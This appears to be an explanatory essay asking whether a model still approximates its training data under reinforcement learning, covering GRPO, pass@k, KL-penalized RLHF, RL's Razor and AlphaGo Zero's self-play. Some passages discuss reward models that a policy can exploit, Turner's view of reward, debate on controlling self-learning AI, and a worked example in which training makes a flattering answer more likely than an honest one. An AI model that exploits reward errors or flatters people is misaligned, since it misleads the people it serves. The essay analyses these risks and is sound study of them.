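# Does a model still approximate its training data when reinforcement learning generates that data?

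## The claim that a model approximates its data, and how reinforcement learning changes the data

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. During pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights until it predicts the next token well across a very large, fixed body of mostly human text. Later they often apply reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and each update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The base model is the model before reinforcement learning. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a rule that gives each possible output a probability, and they call one complete output sampled during training a rollout.

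Pretraining suggests the approximation claim, which is that a trained model behaves as a close approximation to the distribution of its training data, and that larger models come closer. James Betker, who had then worked at OpenAI for almost a year, put the claim bluntly in a blog post, *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (jbetker, 2023). Betker had trained many generative models and found that, given enough weights and training time, nearly all those trained on the same dataset converged to the same point. Even image generators with quite different architectures produced the same images. Betker concluded that a model's behavior is "determined by your dataset, nothing else", and on this view the names ChatGPT and Claude refer to datasets. Betker also concluded that architecture, optimizer and training settings only affect how efficiently computing power is used to approximate the dataset.

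The post contains no measurements, and its concrete examples are image generators trained on fixed collections. Going from those to ChatGPT and Claude is a large step, because their makers also train them on text the models write themselves.

### A fixed target

The mathematics behind the claim is short. The pretraining loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. It splits into two parts:

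loss = entropy of the data + KL divergence from data to model

The entropy is the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect predictor. The KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution is from the data's, in nats if the logarithms are natural, and is zero only when the two are identical. As *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) points out, the entropy depends only on the data. Training can therefore lower only the KL divergence, so extra capacity helps only by bringing the model closer to the data's fixed distribution.

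Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, measured how this happens as models grow. They fitted the loss with a constant plus a term that shrinks as a power of model size, and interpreted the constant as the entropy and the shrinking term as the KL divergence. For web images reduced to 8×8 pixels, they estimated the entropy at 3.12 nats per token, or about 600 nats per image. The loss exceeds this entropy by roughly 20 nats per image for a model with a million parameters, and by roughly 4 for one with a billion.

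This reading assumes that an infinitely large model with unlimited data could match the distribution exactly. Henighan and colleagues could not yet estimate the entropy of language, so nobody could tell from their fits how close a language model had come. It is also uncertain how fast models approach the distribution, though neither uncertainty changes which distribution they approach. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that at very large scales the loss falls more slowly than the power law predicts.

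### The two gradients

Training follows a gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights improves the objective fastest. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, write out the gradient for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on example answers and has the same form as pretraining, next to the gradient for reinforcement learning. For a prompt x, an output y and a policy π, with signs chosen so that both point uphill:

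- Learning from a dataset D: the average of ∇ log π(y | x), over pairs (x, y) drawn from D.
- Policy gradient: the average of r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x), over prompts x and outputs y drawn from π itself.

Both lines contain ∇ log π(y | x), the direction that makes output y more likely. The policy gradient multiplies it by the reward r and averages over the model's current outputs. Every update changes π, so the next average is over a different distribution. Eysenbach and Zhang (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the reinforcement learning objective contains no dataset; a reward defines the problem, and the policy generates the examples.

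Wu and colleagues show that learning from a dataset is equivalent to a policy gradient in which the reward is 1 for reproducing the reference answer exactly and 0 for anything else, and each sample is weighted by 1/π(y | x), the inverse of the probability the model gives it. Suppose the current model gives the reference answer a probability of one in a million. Sampling would produce it about once in a million tries, and the weight would then count it a million times, so its rarity would not reduce its effect on the model. In practice nobody needs to sample, because the dataset supplies the answer. Ordinary policy gradients lack this weight, so the same answer would contribute a millionth as much. A dataset can therefore teach a model something it would almost never write, which reward alone can hardly do.

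Wu and colleagues also tried cancelling the weight during supervised training, which loosens the fit to tokens that the model gives low probability. For the small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 15.9% before training, 18.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6% after fine-tuning with the weight cancelled. At least in that setting, the model was more accurate when it was trained to approximate the examples less closely.

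Much of a reinforcement learning run stays fixed. For example, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program such as an answer checker or a set of unit tests computes the score. The run also included a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for diverging from a reference model.

| Element | During the run | In DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
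|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Fixed | Mathematics, coding and logic questions, 32 per update |
| Reward rule | Fixed | Correctness of the answer, plus a check of its format |
| Environment | Fixed | Answer checker, compiler and test cases |
| Starting weights | Fixed | DeepSeek-V3-Base |
| Rollouts | Change as the policy changes | 16 per question |
| Reference model | Changes in jumps | Latest policy takes its place every 400 updates |

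The model trained on about 5.3 million of its own outputs, over 10,400 updates of 512 outputs each. The outputs grew steadily longer and more often checked and reconsidered earlier steps, so the text used in late updates was unlike the text used in early ones.

### When the data depends on the model

The 2023 post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* states the underlying assumption in causal terms. Pretraining text already exists, so the model's predictions cannot alter it. Training therefore gives the model no incentive to choose a token for its effect on later text. In particular, the model cannot lower its loss by steering a passage toward a more predictable ending, because the ending is already written. The post calls this property consequence-blindness. It says the assumption partly breaks down once models train on text that models wrote, but leaves open what follows from that.

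The assumption fails completely in policy-gradient training. Early tokens affect later ones, the reward comes at the end, and the update applies to the whole output. If a line that rechecks the arithmetic makes a correct final answer more likely, training reinforces that line because of that effect, even if such lines are rare in human solutions.

Synthetic data, meaning examples that a model wrote, does not always change during training. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) counts examples from an earlier model as externally supplied to the model now learning from them. A stored file of machine-written solutions is therefore a fixed target. *TMS* (2026) similarly contrasts supervised fine-tuning, where the target is fixed, with reinforcement learning, where the distribution of responses shifts with the policy. On-policy training strictly means training on outputs sampled from the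 current version of the model, and large runs only approximate this. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, sampled 8,192 outputs at a time and spread them over 16 updates, so every update after the first used outputs from an earlier version of the model.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes an experiment that isolates the effect of where the training data comes from. Two versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter model were fine-tuned on correct solutions only, one using samples from the initial model and the other using fresh samples from the current model as training progressed. They performed about equally early on, when their data was nearly the same, but the version with fresh samples later performed clearly better.

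*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) uses a toy game to show how far such a loop can take a model. A player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that opens with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses. Suppose a predictor is trained on players who choose at random, then asked to play as a winner would. Two thirds of the random players' wins open with a heart, because most players who open with a diamond choose a heart later and lose. A perfect predictor therefore opens with a heart two thirds of the time and wins only two thirds of its games, although choosing three diamonds would win every game. Training on more data from the same players would not raise its win rate.

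Retraining the predictor on its own wins helps. Under Douglas and colleagues' update rule, the share of diamond openings rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5, and continues toward 1. The policy ends up far from the population it first imitated. But the winning sequence already appeared in one of every eight games in the original data, so the example doesn't show whether such a loop can reach behavior that the data hardly contained.

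### GRPO, and groups in which every attempt fails

Most of the experiments on reasoning models use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* introduced. For each question the current model writes a group of outputs, and a checker or reward model scores them. The algorithm then gives output i an advantage:

advantage of i = (reward of i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

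The policy gradient weights every token of the output by that advantage. Outputs that score above the group's average become more likely and the rest become less likely, with a limit on how much a large change in probability can count.

Suppose a question gets 16 rollouts, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If four are correct, the mean reward is 0.25, and each correct output gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one is correct, it gets about +3.87 and the others about −0.26. If none is correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the question affects the update only through the KL penalty, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes. The same holds when all 16 are correct.

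For hard questions, most groups are empty. If the model solves a problem with probability 0.001, all 16 attempts fail with probability 0.999¹⁶, or about 98%, and it needs about 63 groups on average to get one with any signal. Larger groups help a little, but with the 64 outputs per question that *DeepSeekMath* used, 94% are still empty. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through its questions only 1.6 times, so a problem this hard would have had about a 2.5% chance of ever producing a reward gradient if its success rate had stayed at 0.001. Practice on easier problems can raise that rate, and several of the cases depend on whether it does and by how much.

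Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, calls such problems the dead zone. Models trained with plain GRPO solved only about 35% of a difficult set of mathematics problems within 16 attempts. The signal is strongest when roughly half the attempts succeed, because the group then has the most pairs of correct and incorrect outputs to compare. Some training recipes discard groups that provide no signal, which saves computation but, as Beliaev notes, cannot create a correct rollout where the model has none. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a strong negative correlation (r = −0.86) between the share of all-fail problems and model performance across checkpoints. This correlation is hard to interpret as causal, since a weaker model will fail more problems anyway.

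Beliaev's remedy gives the model the start of a correct solution, shortens this prefix as the model improves, and finally removes it. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, this more than doubled accuracy on held-out problems compared with plain GRPO at equal training compute. The solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, so the method gets out of the dead zone by bringing back text that the learner did not write.

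### Measuring what lies within reach

A problem that a model solves once in a thousand tries looks unsolved in an ordinary test. To detect such abilities, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* to test Codex, an early programming model from OpenAI. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt at each, and 70.2% with 100 attempts at each.

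For a problem with success probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A single attempt would almost certainly fail whether p is 0.01 or 0.0001, but with 256 attempts the chance of at least one success is about 0.92 for p = 0.01 and about 0.025 for p = 0.0001.

In practice p is unknown, and putting an estimate of it into the formula gives a biased answer. Chen and colleagues therefore draw n samples, where n is larger than k (they used 200), count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that a random choice of k from the n includes at least one correct sample. For one Codex model, near-deterministic sampling gave the best pass@1 and much more random sampling gave the best pass@100, so a difference between two models' scores can partly reflect sampling settings rather than training.

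Researchers can use pass@k to tell whether training sharpened a model or expanded its practical support, the set of outputs it produces often enough to appear within a stated number of samples. Sharpening raises pass@1 but not pass@k at large k, meaning the model now reliably produces outputs it used to produce occasionally. Expansion means that pass@k rises at large k, so the model can solve new problems within k samples. The distinction depends on k. If training raises the probability of solving a problem in one sample from 0.0001 to 0.01, that counts as expansion at k = 256, but at k = 65,536 the base model would almost surely have solved the problem already.

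### Counting reward and environment as data

A defender of the approximation claim can reply by widening the meaning of "data". *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data* (Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta, 2020) gives this idea a formal basis by treating reinforcement learning as a search for a good policy and good data at once. Many algorithms then amount to repeated rounds of sampling from the policy, weighting the samples by reward, and fitting the policy to the weighted samples by ordinary supervised learning. Within a single round, the model does approximate a dataset. Eysenbach and Zhang derive the best dataset for each round, which is the policy's own distribution multiplied by the reward and rescaled to sum to one. With a right-or-wrong reward, that is what the model already writes, minus the failures.

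Industry uses the wider sense more loosely. Laboratories now train models on environments. In an example from Epoch AI, a research group, the environment is a working copy of a spreadsheet program. The model gets a task, such as building a table of revenue by region, and a grader compares the result with a reference solution. Mechanize's *Sweatshop data is over* treats such environments as the successor to text. It notes that the language model GPT-3 could do far more than the Go program AlphaGo Zero despite less training compute, and attributes this mainly to GPT-3 having trained on natural language rather than Go games. Mechanize's business is training environments, so it has an interest in the comparison, but its point about breadth is fair.

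Betker's dataset exists before training begins, so in principle anyone could inspect it and predict the model. In the wider sense, the dataset includes what the model generates during reinforcement learning, so it can't be inspected in full until the run has produced it. It also depends on settings that Betker dismissed as mere means to an end, such as group size, which affects how often a rare success enters the data.

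The choice of algorithm can also change the data that a model generates, even when the starting weights and the reward are the same. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a problem in which the base model finds the best response within about six samples on average. Plain policy-gradient training then raises the expected reward at every step while the probability of the best response falls to almost zero, and recovery takes exponentially many steps. A penalty for moving away from the base model does not prevent this, but regularly resetting the penalty's reference to the latest policy, as DeepSeek-AI did every 400 updates, mitigates it. The construction is artificial and needs graded rewards, because with one prompt and a right-or-wrong reward, the expected reward is the probability of success.

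The wider claim could also become empty, because no result could count against it if "data" means whatever the model learned from. It keeps some content if its defenders specify the prompts, reward, environment and base model in advance and predict the result. One such prediction follows from the loop itself. Filtering can only keep what the policy already produces, so reward should sharpen the base model and rarely expand it. Yet many rounds of small shifts might lead the policy to outputs that the base model would never have produced in any feasible number of samples, and the same formula allows for that too. Is the approximation claim false under reinforcement learning, or does it survive once reward and environment count as data? If it survives, does it still predict anything about a model before training?

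## Preference training with a penalty for drifting from the base model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people choosing the better output from each of many pairs. Developers train a reward model to predict those choices, then train the language model to write outputs that the reward model scores highly. The RLHF Book credits this method with enabling ChatGPT's success, though it is now only one part of post-training. The usual version subtracts a penalty from the reward for drifting from the base model. The claim that a model still approximates its training data is strongest when this penalty is used.

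Without the penalty, the policy with the highest average reward puts all its probability on the single best-scoring output, or on several if they tie, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. This is true even if the reward is perfect. In an example from Korbak's blog version, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, a text earned a reward of 1 if it contained the word "Paris" and 0 otherwise. Infinitely many sentences qualify, and repeating the word earns nothing extra, but the model still ended up with very little variety, mentioning Paris as often as it could.

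### A target that nobody wrote down

With the penalty, training maximizes

objective = average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the base model, and KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over outputs y that the policy π writes. The number β sets how much reward each nat of drift costs. To find the best policy, define a new distribution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all possible outputs, so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log π*(y) − β log π₀(y) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective cancels the π₀ terms and leaves

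objective = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is largest, at zero, when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum.

Like the pretraining loss, the result is a constant plus a divergence from a fixed distribution. The rollouts change throughout the run, but this target distribution does not, because it depends only on the base model, the reward and β, which stay fixed. The target is as well defined as a dataset, although nobody collected samples from it or wrote it down.

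The divergence in RLHF runs in the opposite direction from the one in pretraining. Pretraining averages over the data, so it heavily penalizes a model for neglecting anything the data contains. The RLHF objective averages over the model's own outputs and mainly penalizes writing things that the target makes unlikely. A model that cannot match the target exactly can therefore do fairly well by covering only part of it.

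### Reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood, and π* as the posterior. If r(y) is the logarithm of the probability that text y is inoffensive, and β is 1, then π* is exactly the base model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Training adjusts the weights to approximate this posterior, a method called variational inference. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that the update is modest when the penalty is strong, and that weakening the penalty makes the reward count as near-certain evidence.

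Korbak and colleagues conclude that the method works because it matches a distribution, rather than because it maximizes reward. Their evidence is that reward maximization degenerates without the penalty, while other methods that match a target distribution work well without being reinforcement learning. If they are right, the trained model still approximates a distribution, which is an edited version of the one learned from text.

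In RLHF, the human comparisons are also a fixed dataset. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* compares RLHF with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to the comparisons by supervised learning, without a reward model or sampling. It proves that the two methods reach the same policy if optimization is exact, the reward model and the policy can express the same reward functions, and the policy class contains the ideal solutions. Under those conditions, the claim that a model approximates its training data holds almost literally, because the base model and the comparisons determine the final policy.

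The file contains people's judgments, however, and the reward model can fit them inaccurately. Korbak and colleagues note that annotators agreed with one another only 68% to 72% of the time in two well-known projects, and that reward models score some outputs wrongly in ways a language model can exploit. Errors in the reward have an exponential effect on the target distribution. With β = 0.2, an output that the reward model overrates by 1 becomes about 148 times more likely relative to the others.

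A reader of the blog post objected that staying close to web text was "more of a hack", and that developers should specify what they want and optimize for it. Korbak replied that a perfect reward model may be unrealistic, and that if web text already roughly reflects human preferences, the reward model only needs to work on text that resembles it. This defense is weaker for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer.

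### How far the target can lie from the base model

A right-or-wrong reward makes the size of the change easy to calculate. If the base model succeeds with probability p, the formula multiplies its odds of success by exp(1/β):

target success = p · exp(1/β) / (p · exp(1/β) + 1 − p)

| Base success rate | β | Target success rate | Divergence from base model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 2.1 |
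| 0.000001 | 0.2 | 0.00015 | 0.0006 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | above 0.999999 | 4.6 |
| 0.000001 | 0.05 | 0.998 | 13.8 |

With β = 0.2, a problem that the base model solves once in a hundred tries has a target success rate above one half, while a one-in-a-million problem is still almost never solved. Lowering β to 0.05 makes success on the second problem nearly certain. The change happens over a narrow range around β ≈ 0.072, where the target success rate for that problem passes one half. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β.

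The same formula can therefore describe a slight reweighting of the base model's outputs or their near-total replacement. In the last row, nearly everything the target policy writes is text that the base model would produce about once in a million attempts. The formula relates the two models but does not guarantee that they are close.

At every β, the target distribution preserves the base model's relative probabilities for outputs with equal reward. If the base model solves a problem by algebra nine times as often as by geometry, and both solutions earn full reward, the target keeps that nine-to-one ratio even as the success rate rises to 0.998. Someone who knew the base model, the reward and β could predict this before training, so the approximation claim is still testable here.

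### When training stops short of the target

The optimum describes a trained model only if training gets near it, which may not happen for the one-in-a-million problem. DeepSeek-R1-Zero sampled about 26 answers to each question over its whole run. If the success rate never rose, the chance of seeing even one success would be roughly 1 in 40,000. Without a success to reinforce, the policy stays near the base model on a problem however small β is, and so ends up closer to the base model than the formula predicts.

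Stopping early can also act like a penalty. Korbak and colleagues note that average reward during RLHF rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, which their Bayesian account did not yet explain. The formula gives the same relation when the rewards of the base model's outputs follow a normal distribution. If their standard deviation is σ, the optimum for a given β gains σ²/β in average reward at a divergence of σ²/(2β²) nats, so the gain is σ times the square root of twice the divergence. A run that stops early may therefore resemble the optimum for a larger β, although nothing guarantees that training passes through these optima.

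*Conditioning Predictive Models* likewise reports that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training at a chosen KL threshold. The penalties can raise the reward model's score at a given divergence without raising the true reward. In a comment on Korbak's post, Jacob Hilton expected that developers could drop the penalty entirely if they tuned PPO, a common RLHF algorithm, to limit how much the policy changes at each step. Korbak agreed this was plausible, but he counted early stopping and such limits as implicit KL penalties, so he still saw the training as updating a prior.

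The equivalence between RLHF and DPO also fails in practice. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* compares ordinary and online DPO by training two small Pythia models to summarize text and having GPT-4o judge their summaries against human-written ones. Ordinary DPO trained on the stored comparisons. In the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries per prompt, a reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. Both versions used the same starting model, loss and number of gradient steps.

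| Model | Starting model's win rate | DPO on stored comparisons | DPO on fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 26.2% | 49.7% | 56.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 30.5% | 54.9% | 60.8% |

Sampling from the model cannot create new information about what people prefer, so the stored comparisons already contained everything the online version learned about preferences. The paper's preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a reward model can learn the judgment from limited data, and reinforcement learning only has to search among policies that are best under some simple reward model. The two methods can therefore produce noticeably different models from the same human data, even where they have the same target in theory.

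### When the reference model moves

The derivation assumes that π₀ stays fixed, but DeepSeek-AI periodically reset its reference to the latest policy. Suppose training reached the optimum before each reset. Each stage would then multiply in another factor of exp(r/β), so n stages would give the same policy as one stage with β/n. With β = 0.2, a success rate of one in a million would rise as follows:

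- After one stage: 0.00015
- After two: 0.022
- After three: 0.77
- After four: 0.998

Four stages with the stronger penalty thus end where a single stage with β = 0.05 would. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run was long enough for 26 stages. Each stage probably stopped well short of its optimum, so this calculation overstates the drift. Even so, a penalty of this kind limits how fast the model changes without setting a fixed boundary around the original base model. Resetting can also make learning easier. At a success rate of 0.022, about 30% of groups of 16 attempts contain at least one success, whereas at one in a million almost none do.

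The Pythia experiments include one such second stage, in which online DPO started from the model that ordinary DPO had produced and used that model as its reference. The smaller model's win rate rose to 59.3%, above the 56.1% from online DPO alone. The larger model reached 59.4%, slightly below its 60.8% without the extra stage. Moving the reference allows the model to drift further, but this doesn't always improve it.

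### Training without a penalty

Many reinforcement learning runs for reasoning have no KL penalty. Without one, and with a right-or-wrong reward, every policy that always succeeds is optimal, whether or not it resembles the base model. The training process, rather than the objective, then determines which of these policies results.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that on-policy training favors the solution closest to the starting model. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. Some models learned by reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty, and others by supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The SFT solutions for mathematics came from DeepSeek-R1, and those for chemistry from GPT-4o. The researchers trained dozens of models with different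 settings and compared each model's performance on the new task with how much it had forgotten, which they measured for the language models on six unrelated benchmarks.

The models trained by reinforcement learning improved on the new tasks and kept nearly the same scores on the old benchmarks. The SFT models reached similar accuracy only by losing earlier abilities, most sharply in mathematics. Shenfeld and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs with those of the starting model. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical structure, a model trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.94, and an SFT model of similar accuracy scored 0.56.

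To find out what determined forgetting, researchers built a small image task on which they could train a network to convergence. The network had to classify a handwritten digit as odd or even by outputting any digit with the same parity, so many different answer patterns were equally correct. The KL divergence from the starting network, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across both training methods, while the size of the weight changes accounted for at most 58%. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

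Two further experiments show that the source of the examples, rather than the algorithm, kept the models close to where they started. In the digit task, the researchers calculated the correct labels closest to the network's existing predictions. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. On the chemistry task, they compared four algorithms that differed in whether they used the model's own samples and whether they learned from wrong answers. The two that used the model's own samples kept it closer to its starting point, including one that trained only on correct samples.

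The accompanying theorem covers right-or-wrong rewards. If the available policies form a suitably simple mathematical family, policy-gradient training converges to the policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy π₀ among those that always succeed. Neural networks don't generally form such a family, so for them the theorem is a plausible explanation but not a guarantee. The theorem also concerns KL(π ‖ π₀), whereas the best predictor of forgetting was KL(π₀ ‖ π), though it was only slightly better (96% against 93%).

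Even the closest successful policy can be far from the starting model. The proof implies that the smallest possible divergence for an always-successful policy is −log p, where p is the starting model's success rate. That is 0.7 nats if the model already succeeds half the time, 4.6 nats at one in a hundred and 13.8 at one in a million. In the ideal case, removing the penalty thus produces the same distribution as letting β shrink toward zero, which is the starting model's distribution with its failures removed. The experiments support this tendency for models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on single tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues say that how it behaves in frontier-scale models is unknown, and they did not study runs that reuse samples from older versions of the policy, as many large runs do.

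### An environment that answers back

In the cases so far, the model writes the whole output, but an agent that searches the web or runs code writes only part of it, and its environment supplies the rest. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the formula for trajectories, meaning complete sequences of states, and the algebra is the same. But reaching the optimum it gives can require changing the probabilities of the environment's responses as well as the agent's own outputs, and the agent cannot choose those responses.

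Suppose an agent's base model chooses actions A and B half the time each. A always earns 0.6, while B earns 1 or 0 with equal probability, so it averages 0.5. With β = 0.2, reweighting whole trajectories puts 79% of the probability on B, because it boosts the trajectories where B earns 1 so much that B appears to succeed 99% of the time. In the real environment, B still succeeds only half the time. The best policy the agent can follow under the KL penalty weights each action by its average reward and chooses A 62% of the time.

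In a discussion of a related formula, Korbak called this problem an optimism bias, meaning that the agent behaves as if the environment would always produce the best next state. The correction restores a definite target, but that target depends on the environment's behavior as well as on the base model and the reward, so it can't be calculated from the human text alone. The two calculations agree when the environment is deterministic, as with a proof checker that always gives the same verdict on a given proof.

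When a reader asked about interactive settings, Korbak accepted that a policy might collapse to one best action in each situation, and that this is arguably what reinforcement learning is for. He thought the disagreement depended on whether people want a decision-maker or a model of a distribution over texts. For a decision-maker, staying close to the original distribution might matter only as a means to good performance.

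### The argument that reward only selects data

Some writers go further and argue that reward is best seen as a way to choose what a model learns from. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner disputes the assumption that reinforcement learning produces agents that seek reward. Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. The essay covers policy-gradient algorithms, in which reward scales the updates to the network. If a model earned reward by fetching pizza, training strengthened the computations that led it to fetch pizza, and Turner sees no reason to conclude that the model now wants the reward itself.

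The mathematics supports the description of the update. If a model trains on its own samples with no outside reward, the average update is zero, because probabilities sum to one, so raising some lowers others. As Korbak pointed out in another discussion, improvement then has to come from access to the reward and the environment. But a commenter on *Models don't get reward* warns that the selection metaphor leaves out that the samples change as the policy changes. The commenter adds that when two policies have equal reward, training is less likely to find the one whose slightly worse versions fail badly.

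Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, raises a related difficulty with controlling a model through its data. If an AI keeps learning from its experience, it may change so much that earlier experiments on it no longer apply. Nora Belrose replied that developers can include such learning in their experiments and see what happens in different environments. She accepted that learning from fresh experience is less stable than learning from stored data, but argued that the instability harms capabilities too, so one would need a specific argument for why it would harm alignment much more without developers noticing.

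Sam Marks gave the best reply to Pope and Belrose's wider optimism. He wrote that if human evaluators systematically score what looks good above what is good, "then good priors won't save us". He allowed an exception for stopping training early, but wanted a stronger argument that the model would be reliably aligned by then.

The KL formula shows when each side would be right. Suppose the base model is 1,000 times as likely to give an honest answer as a flattering one, and the reward model scores the flattering answer higher by 1. At β = 0.2, the honest answer is still about seven times as likely under the target policy, but at β = 0.1, the flattering answer is about 22 times as likely.

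## Self-play in board games and in language models

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in 2017, started from random weights, so it had no base model to stay close to. It learned by self-play, in which a system makes its own training data by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports that it beat the strongest existing Go program without having seen any human games. AlphaZero later learned chess in the same way.

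### A fixed improvement step with a moving target

AlphaGo Zero has one neural network, which takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A tree search uses these outputs to look ahead. Before every move it runs 1,600 simulations, each of which follows a line of play until it reaches a position that is new to the search. The network evaluates that position, and the result updates the average value of every move on the way there. At each step, a simulation chooses the move with the highest score:

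score = average value so far + c · P · √(visits to all moves) / (1 + visits to this move)

P is the network's probability for the move, and the constant c sets how much the search explores. At first the search mostly follows the network's probabilities, but as visits accumulate, it depends more on the values it has found. For the first 30 moves of a game, each move's share of the visits becomes its search probability. After that, the most visited move gets all the probability.

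The search usually picks much stronger moves than the network would alone. Training adjusts the network to match the search probabilities and to predict the winner. The loss for moves is an average of −log p, as in pretraining, but the targets are the search's choices instead of the next words of human text. The updated network then guides a new search, which produces better games to learn from.

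Within each round, the network approximates a dataset of moves somewhat better than its own, and the dataset changes as soon as the network learns to match them. The rules of Go and the improvement step stay fixed. The dataset would stop changing only if the search could no longer improve on the network, as with perfect play. The rules determine perfect play, but nobody can calculate it, so counting the rules as data gives little help in predicting the program's moves.

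Search also avoids a weakness of ordinary policy gradients, which can reinforce a move only after sampling it. If the network gives a good opening move a probability of 1% and the search spends 800 of its 1,600 simulations on it, the network then trains toward 50% for that move, even if the program plays something else. A policy gradient would sample the move only about once in 100 visits to the position. The search provides the training target directly, as a dataset does in supervised learning.

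The program also needs to consider moves that its network rates as unlikely. At the start of each search, random noise makes up a quarter of the move probabilities, so the program may try any legal move. This is feasible because a position has at most 362 options, including a pass. As a safeguard, a new network starts generating games only if it wins more than 55% of 400 games against the current best network.

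AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. AlphaGo Zero then won 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games and won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm but started from human games and relied on some hand-written features. Much of this strength came from search. On a rating scale where a 200-point lead means winning 75% of games, the larger system scored 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it.

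### The better imitator and the better player

Silver and colleagues also trained a network with the same architecture on games between human amateurs, then tested how often each network's top choice matched the move a professional had played.

| Network | Training | Professional moves matched | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 blocks | Human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| 20 blocks | Self-play, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
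| 40 blocks | Self-play, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The human-trained network predicted human moves more accurately than a self-play network of the same size, by 5.3 percentage points. But it was the weaker player, and the self-play program was beating it within 24 hours of training. Silver and colleagues write that the human-trained network was also better at predicting who won professional games, but the errors they list are lower for the self-play network.

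A network that had seen no human games chose the professional's move 49% of the time, so agreement with human data does not prove that a model learned from it. Strong players will often find the same good moves, whether or not they learned from human games. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard corner sequences during training, and later preferred variations that were previously unknown. Human beginners learn ladders, a type of capturing sequence, early, but AlphaGo Zero learned them much later in its training.

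### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for chess ideas in AlphaZero that human play lacks. They began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. For each position, they searched for a direction in the network's internal activations that separated the line AlphaZero chose from the lines it rejected. They treated each direction as a candidate concept.

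They kept a concept only if it could be taught and appeared to be new. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified the concept and checked whether that version then chose better moves in other such positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. To test novelty, they compared activations from 17,184 positions in AlphaZero's games with those from the same number of positions in human games, and kept the concepts that AlphaZero's games accounted for better than human games did. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

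Four leading grandmasters, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and attempted new ones. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

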